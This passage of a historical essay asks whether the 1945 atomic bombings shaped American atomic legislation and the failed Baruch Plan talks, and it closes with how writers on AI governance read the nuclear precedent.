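The novelty of international ownership is weak evidence that the bombings produced the proposals. Acheson's consultants chose ownership because inspection had practical weaknesses, and a similar group with seven free weeks could have reached the same conclusion in 1944.

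### An idea without a policy

Supporters of the first view can reply that none of these plans was a policy. Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Bohr's, Stimson kept the Bush-Conant memorandum to himself, and the Interim Committee postponed the last one. All were short, and few people knew of them. Bush and Conant's wartime files were in a cabinet under a stairwell until 1958, according to PBS's *The Bush Conant Files*. Voters, senators and foreign delegates could not have taken the idea from those files. So far as the United States had a policy on 5 August 1945, it was joint secrecy with Britain, and Byrnes wanted to use the bomb as leverage.

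The reply is strong, but it does not prove that the bombings turned the idea into a policy. Potsdam ended on 2 August, four days before Hiroshima, so the committee's reason for waiting had already gone. Japan's surrender then removed the main reason for secrecy. Bush had told Roosevelt at the White House meeting in September 1944 that the government should disclose almost everything about the project when the war ended or when it used the bomb. Roosevelt said he was glad that Bush was preparing for this. If Japan had surrendered in July, Americans would probably still have learned about the bomb within months.

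The people also stayed the same, with Stimson, Bush and Conant all working on international control again after the war. They would probably have proposed something similar even if no bomb had fallen on a city, but it is much less clear whether they would have won. Byrnes opposed them until his own approach failed, and without the public alarm of August 1945 they would have had fewer allies. The wartime papers explain the contents of the American plan well but do little to explain why a government adopted it.

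### The domestic law before Hiroshima

The McMahon Act passes the same test more easily, because its drafting had gone further. Bush, Conant and Irvin Stewart, one of Bush's senior staff, wrote a proposal for domestic legislation in July 1944, and Conant gave it to Stimson that September. That same month, Roosevelt told Bush he wanted a law while the war was still on. In June 1945 the Interim Committee asked one of its members, George Harrison, to prepare a bill. Two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, drafted it.

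They proposed a commission of five civilians and four officers, with broad powers over property, plants and research. When the Interim Committee went through the draft on 19 July, its members raised most of the issues that Congress would fight over for the next year:

- Bush and Conant wanted only civilians on the commission. Royall answered that officers would protect the military interest and help the bill pass quickly.
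- Conant objected to the commission's sweeping powers over research. The committee agreed that the bill should require some measurable limit below which universities could work freely.
- Bush thought the censorship rules too broad, and the committee generally agreed that excessive secrecy might cost the United States its lead.

Marbury saw no need for special powers to make international agreements, since the government could make treaties anyway. The committee sent the draft back for revision less than three weeks before Hiroshima.

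### The May-Johnson bill and the scientists' revolt

After the bombings made the project public, the lawyers could consult other departments. The State Department objected that it was still trying to work out an international agreement, but Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill on 3 October 1945 with Truman's support.

Under the May-Johnson bill, the commissioners would work part-time, and a powerful administrator and deputy, who might be serving military officers, would run the program. Anyone who broke the security rules would face heavy fines and prison. May allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October. Groves, Bush and Conant testified for the bill, and Bush and Conant defended the kind of powers they had criticized in July. Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence also found it acceptable, as Atomic Archive notes, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings.

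Many of the scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge opposed the May-Johnson bill. Szilard and others went to Washington, found allies in Congress and won a second day of hearings on 18 October. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes their fear that military control would lead other countries to think Americans saw atomic energy as a weapon to guard. They also expected the secrecy rules to drive young researchers out of the field. Senator Arthur Vandenberg held up the bill in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support.

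Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, chaired a new Special Committee on Atomic Energy and introduced a substitute bill on 20 December. He proposed five full-time commissioners, made no exception for serving officers and put the weapons in civilian custody. The early version was liberal about research. Groves disliked the weak security provisions, the small military role and civilian custody of the bombs.

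The bill was also part of American plans for international control. Truman (1946) wrote to McMahon on 1 February that the commission should be able to carry out immediately any international agreement on inspection, bomb material or the spread of information. A paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, since published by the State Department, recommended passing domestic legislation quickly to help the United States act soundly abroad.

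### The spy news and the final text

On 16 February 1946 Americans learned that Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk in Ottawa, had defected with evidence of espionage. Canadian authorities arrested 22 people. In his *Notes for Chapter Nine* to *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, the historian Gregg Herken names Groves as a possible source for a Washington columnist who reported that the Russians were seeking atomic secrets. McMahon called a closed session with Groves, Byrnes and J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI. Groves told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed information about the project to Soviet agents.

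Conservative members then rewrote the section on information and changed its title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". The new section created a category called restricted data, which covered the design and manufacture of atomic weapons. Such information was secret from the moment anyone produced it until the government declassified it. Vandenberg also won an amendment creating a Military Liaison Committee, through which the armed services would advise the commission on defense.

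McMahon (1946), in *Atomic power. Atomic energy act of 1946*, reported the revised bill to the full Senate on 19 April. The Senate passed it unopposed by voice vote on 1 June. The House passed its own version, which put a military member on the commission, by 265 votes to 79 on 20 July. Senators led by Vandenberg refused to accept this, and Time reported that the House backed down. Truman signed the compromise on 1 August, and the civilian commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

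The new law fitted badly with the exchange of science that Bush and Conant had wanted in 1944. It barred exchanges with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. In practice, the law imposed Stimson's condition of June 1945, that Americans would share nothing important before control was in place.

Britain and Canada lost most by the McMahon Act. Both had supplied scientists to the wartime project, and Roosevelt had promised Churchill full collaboration at Hyde Park. The American copy of that agreement was lost among Roosevelt's papers. Stimson had to ask the British for a copy in July 1945, and Churchill sent him a photograph of it in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Congress had seen neither that agreement nor the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the American and British governments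 renewed their wartime exchange. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had known of the Quebec Agreement. By then the British were building their own bomb. Congress did not reopen the exchange of weapons information with Britain until 1958.

### Which parts trace to the bombings

The core of the law, a national commission with a monopoly over atomic materials and plants, came from the wartime drafts. The Army had built Oak Ridge and Hanford under emergency powers, and someone had to own and run them in peacetime, so Congress would have needed to pass such a law even if Japan had surrendered before August. The U.S. Congress (1946) stated in the Act's opening section that the bomb's military significance was "evident", and the bombings had certainly made that easier to write. But Congress gave the advance of nuclear research as its reason for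 acting.

The bombings had more to do with who ran the commission. Bush and Conant had failed to get an all-civilian body in July 1945. Getting one took a public revolt by the scientists, which would have been impossible while the project was secret. The scientists owed their sudden fame to the bomb's apparent success in ending the war. Disclosing the project without an attack would also have let them speak, though perhaps to a smaller audience.

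The spy scare explains much of the secrecy, but the secrecy began before it. Royall and Marbury had put broad censorship into their draft before Hiroshima, and the May-Johnson bill kept strict controls. McMahon loosened them in December, and the news from Ottawa gave his opponents the chance to tighten them again. The harsher treatment of allies was due partly to that news and partly to a failure to tell Congress what Roosevelt had signed.

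## The view that the bombings made agreement harder, and why the talks failed

Teller and Conant expected the bomb's use to make agreement easier. In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, predicted that it would make agreement harder. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that every great power had reason to fear the weapon. The Soviet Union might be large enough to survive an atomic attack, but it would still dread losing Moscow and Leningrad. Governments would therefore want an agreement, and only a lack of mutual trust could prevent one.

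This made the first use of the bomb very important. If the United States dropped it on Japan without warning, the scientists argued, other countries would find it hard to trust a nation that had secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly released it. They preferred to show the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, so that the United States could say, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." They did not rule out using it on Japan afterward, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

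The committee also thought that if agreement was impossible, the United States should put off revealing the bomb, because a race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". Other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even. If the Americans kept the bomb secret, their rivals would enter the race reluctantly, without knowing that such a bomb worked.

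Franck and his colleagues predicted that destroying a city without warning would damage trust, and that an arms race would start as soon as anyone disclosed the bomb, even by a harmless test. By proposing a desert demonstration, they gambled that governments would reach agreement before the race got going. Stimson and his advisers, including Oppenheimer, found the recommendations unpersuasive, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011).

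The forecast of three or four years was about right, but the scientists misjudged American opinion. They were certain that the public would support all attempts to make the bomb's use impossible once it knew what the bomb could do, but two months later most Americans approved of the bombings.

### How Moscow read Hiroshima

The Soviet reaction bears out the scientists' prediction about trust, though not for the reason they gave. In the interview *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway, the Stanford political scientist who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, explains that Stalin thought Japan was close to defeat anyway. He was moving troops east to join the war and secure concessions there. He saw the bombing as a cunning move to deprive the Soviet Union of those gains and make it more compliant over Europe. He responded by becoming more difficult, because he thought any concession would convince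 the Americans that pressure worked.

Stalin's crash program to build a bomb began in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The British, who had paused their own project during the war, restarted it.

Franck's committee had expected a wave of horror at the killing of civilians. In Holloway's account, Stalin felt threatened, and the Japanese deaths played little part in his reaction. He might have felt just as threatened if his representatives had watched a huge explosion in the desert. But the demonstration Franck's committee proposed would at least have come with an immediate offer to give up the weapon, whereas after Hiroshima Moscow waited until December for an American proposal.

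One argument against blaming Hiroshima is that the Soviet government had already begun work on a bomb during the war. Franck and colleagues themselves wrote that Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power by 1940. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, also passed the Soviets information from inside the Manhattan Project. Even if the United States had kept quiet after Trinity, Stalin would presumably have heard about the test from his spies.

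Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. One diplomat's memory after so long is weak evidence, especially since Stalin gave his diplomats little freedom. But Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians also think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. He does not seem to have feared the bomb or an arms race much, and he thought he could catch up or make do with larger conventional forces. If that is right, Franck's committee was wrong to assume that every great power would want an agreement, which is a more basic mistake than misjudging the effect of a surprise attack.

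The Soviet program also got help from a semi-technical history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth, which the American government released on 12 August 1945. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Groves had supported publication, partly to mark out what people could safely discuss, and mistakenly thought it would be of little use to the Soviets. The first edition mentioned the unforeseen "poisoning" of the Hanford reactors. Groves cut the mention from the second edition, and Soviet readers noticed when they compared the two. None of this depended on the destruction of a city, and the government might well have published something similar after a demonstration.

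Hiroshima probably sped up the Soviet program and made Stalin more stubborn, but he seems unlikely to have stayed out of the nuclear arms race without it.

### The talks from June to December 1946

After Baruch and Gromyko presented their plans in June, neither government changed its position much. The commission set up its procedures and asked a technical committee whether control was feasible. According to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress (Wu, 1972), the committee reported in October. Meanwhile, both countries continued their atomic programs. The United States tested bombs at Bikini, a Pacific atoll, and continued to produce them.

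By the autumn one of the Soviet delegation's own scientific advisers was unhappy. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist, wrote to Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov and Lavrentii Beria on 12 October, complaining of "passive defense". The Soviet position was weak, he thought, because it appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification. The cables that Molotov and Stalin exchanged over the next weeks, which the Wilson Center has published from the Russian archives, show the position changing:

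- On 27 October Molotov described to Stalin a four-point proposal on disarmament that put a ban on atomic weapons first. The next day Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary.
- On 29 October Molotov presented the four points to the General Assembly and attacked the Baruch Plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly. He warned that one side's atomic bombs might meet atomic bombs "and perhaps something else" from the other.
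- On 7 November he reported that the Americans were criticizing the Soviet proposals for leaving out control. He suggested a fifth point, permanent international control with special inspection bodies inside the Security Council system. Stalin approved it two days later.
- On 14 December a committee of the whole General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on reducing armaments, with most of the wording Molotov wanted.

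The Soviet government had therefore accepted inspection in principle by November, going further than its June proposal suggested. But Molotov proposed the fifth point in answer to American criticism, and he kept inspection under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In the Wilson Center's reading, Stalin and Molotov prepared the Soviet position carefully without necessarily thinking agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its atomic monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding alternative helped him do so. Nothing in this account of the cables concerns the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

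Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up on international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. On 5 December Baruch proposed that the commission include his principles in its report, which was due by the end of the year.

The commission voted on 30 December. A cable the Australian delegation sent home that evening records ten votes in favor, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Australian Delegation, United Nations, 1946). Gromyko objected that the report did not place control within the Security Council system, that its treatment of the veto amounted to revising the United Nations Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should come first. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported in the *New York Herald Tribune* that the commission had reached "a historic agreement on major principles".

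This vote took place in the commission, though some later accounts, including Zaidi and Dafoe's, place it in the Security Council. The difference matters because the two abstentions did not stop the commission from passing the report. The Soviet veto applied only once the report reached the Council. The UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) shows the members still discussing the report on 14 February. In March they sent the problem back to the commission.

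In *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, Truman called the ten-to-none vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". The vote is better evidence of how many friends the United States had than of the proposal's fairness. Skobeltsyn had said that any international control body would probably be American in practice, so the result would not have reassured him. The commission issued a second report in September 1947 and admitted a stalemate in its third, in May 1948. The talks stopped in November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

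### Stages and Wallace's two cards

The order of the steps had drawn objections from the start. When *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, first attacked the Baruch Plan in detail, it asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. An American cabinet member was privately asking much the same question.

In a letter to Truman on 23 July 1946, quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, compared the negotiations to a card game. The Soviet Union held only two cards: the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States held a stockpile of bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases covering half the globe. He wrote that Baruch was asking the Soviets to show both cards at once, after which the Americans would decide whether they wanted "to continue to play the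 game".

Under either plan, the side that went first would have given up its main protection, which was secrecy for the Soviets and weapons for the Americans. Baruch's plan began with a survey of raw materials. If the United States had walked out after the survey, it would have known where Soviet uranium was, and the Soviets would have learned little in return. Gromyko's sequence put the risk on the Americans instead.

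Wallace (1946), in *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, wanted a treaty that would fix "a definite sequence of events" in advance. He thought this the most important single question and believed it was heading for deadlock. He asked how Americans would feel if the Soviet Union had the bomb, 10,000-mile bombers and air bases within a thousand miles of the American coast, and the United States did not. Baruch also wanted the charter to settle the stages, so the two men were closer on this point than their later quarrel suggests. A fixed sequence could take away the American right to stop halfway, but the United States would still be able to stop as long as giving up its bombs was the last step.

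Wallace also thought the veto question was "irrelevant and should never have been raised", according to *Wallace Again*, a New Zealand newspaper report. If a country broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, and no vote in the Council would stop them. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar criticisms.

Truman had asked Wallace to put his views in writing. In a note held by the Truman Library (1946), Truman recalled telling his staff that he had received "a great political document". When Wallace's letter seemed about to leak in September, the Commerce Department published it, and within days Truman demanded his resignation. On 2 October Baruch called Wallace's account of the plan either misinformation or "complete distortion". Wallace replied that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" stance had created the impasse, according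 to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*.

### Four explanations of the failure

Wallace's explanation, one of the four main ones, was that Baruch's terms made the talks fail, and a good deal supports it. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and his additions on punishment and the veto gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse. He had told the public how much the veto mattered, which left him little room to compromise on it. But Acheson's consultants had also left giving up the American bombs until last and required the Soviet Union to open its territory. A gentler negotiator with the original plan would have met the same problem over stages.

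Soviet refusal of inspection is a stronger explanation. Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil, and openness might have weakened his regime. He also had a military reason to refuse, because inspectors would have located the plants and mines that American bombers would need to hit in a preventive attack. Some American generals favored using force before the Soviet Union had a bomb, an idea Wallace condemned in his letter as immoral and stupid. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a general trade-off in which monitoring thorough enough to rule out a secret program also exposes the monitored country to attack. They find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have satisfied Washington without seeming an existential threat to Moscow.

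A third explanation is American reluctance to give up the monopoly. In early 1946 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, advising on the new commission, wrote that progress "should not be hurried" and that the United States should not yet exchange information on raw materials. They doubted that any great power would trust foreign inspectors, and they thought letting them into American plants would violate accepted ideas about patents and trade secrets. So the American military shared some of the Soviet objections to inspection. The chiefs still wanted the United States to lead on international control, because its crowded industrial cities made it an ideal target.

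Many officials also saw no need to hurry. The postwar army was small, so the bomb looked like the cheapest way to defend Europe, and they expected the United States to keep its lead for years. People in wartime Washington had joked that the Russians could never smuggle in a suitcase bomb because they had not worked out how to make the suitcase. The chiefs estimated that a great power would need fifteen to twenty years to make atomic explosives without foreign equipment, and five to seven with it.

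The fourth explanation is the wider quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union. Disputes over Poland, Romania, Germany and later Iran had been reducing American trust since 1945, and Truman's cancellation of wartime aid may have hardened Soviet attitudes. In a speech at the Bolshoi Theater in February 1946, Stalin said that war was inevitable as long as imperialism existed. Holloway thinks the speech alarmed Western readers more than it should have, since Stalin did not want a war. A few weeks later Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. By the time Baruch spoke in June, each government had many reasons to suspect the other's plan, most of them unrelated to Japan.

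### Could the talks have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes, each probably enough to produce it. Better-informed and more open policymaking would not have saved the talks. They suggest five changes that might have, all of them drastic:

- The Soviet Union accepts a junior position in the world. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the fall of 1945.
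- The two powers have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
- They are equal in both conventional and atomic strength, which makes a symmetrical bargain easier to find.
- Their leaders look much further ahead, or fear an arms race far more than they did.
- The United States stops the Soviet program by a preventive strike or by coercion.

The last of these is hardly international control as Bohr or Acheson's consultants understood it. More strikingly, the list does not include a different first use of the bomb, so Zaidi and Dafoe evidently do not think that sparing Hiroshima would have been enough.

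This is open to doubt. They acknowledge that the episode is a single case and that historians have written much less about Soviet policy than about American policy. They also say that the causes were connected, which weakens the idea that each was sufficient. Distrust made the stages harder to arrange, inspection more frightening and the monopoly more attractive. Reducing distrust early might have eased several obstacles at once, which is roughly what Franck's committee hoped to achieve. But Soviet policy depended on Stalin, and almost everything known about him suggests he would have wanted a bomb anyway.

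### How writers on AI read the episode

Cooper's essay reflects a common expectation that governments will act on AI once a disaster has shown them the danger. A milder version appears in the research literature. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of them treat the 1940s as evidence that a new technology can briefly lead governments to consider proposals they would normally dismiss. Hatz adds that most such proposals eventually fail.

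Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect much less from a warning shot. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody would get the chance to learn from a disaster caused by an AI far more capable than people. Any disaster that people survived would come from a weaker system, and the survivors might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a plague, for example, AI companies could say they had to hurry to build better defenses. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that COVID did not lead the world to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory accident as its cause.

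They do think a disaster can help people who already have a plan. After the September 2001 attacks, American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the occasion to do it, although Iraq was largely unconnected with the attacks. The record of 1945 fits this well, since Vannevar Bush and Conant had their proposals ready. It also suggests that a warning can speed up a race even when nobody misreads its cause. Everyone knew what had destroyed Hiroshima, and Stalin responded by trying to build an atomic bomb as fast as he could.

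Other writers focus on the terms of the American offer. Hatz describes work by Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They warn that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. In their view, the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants an AI agreement while one country is still ahead.

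Others distrust the whole comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Gibbons finds the comparison useful as a warning about giving a few individuals enormous power, whether they are presidents or heads of AI companies. But a president who launches a missile causes the harm directly, whereas the harm from an AI model may come from people who misuse it after its release. Hatz cites critics who add that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop it, that it is hard to detect, and that experts disagree about its risks.

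Hatz replies that comparing two different cases can still be useful, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is a fair defense of studying the Baruch Plan as a warning. It gives less support to Cooper's argument, because Cooper uses the 1940s to predict how governments will behave, which works only if the two cases are alike.
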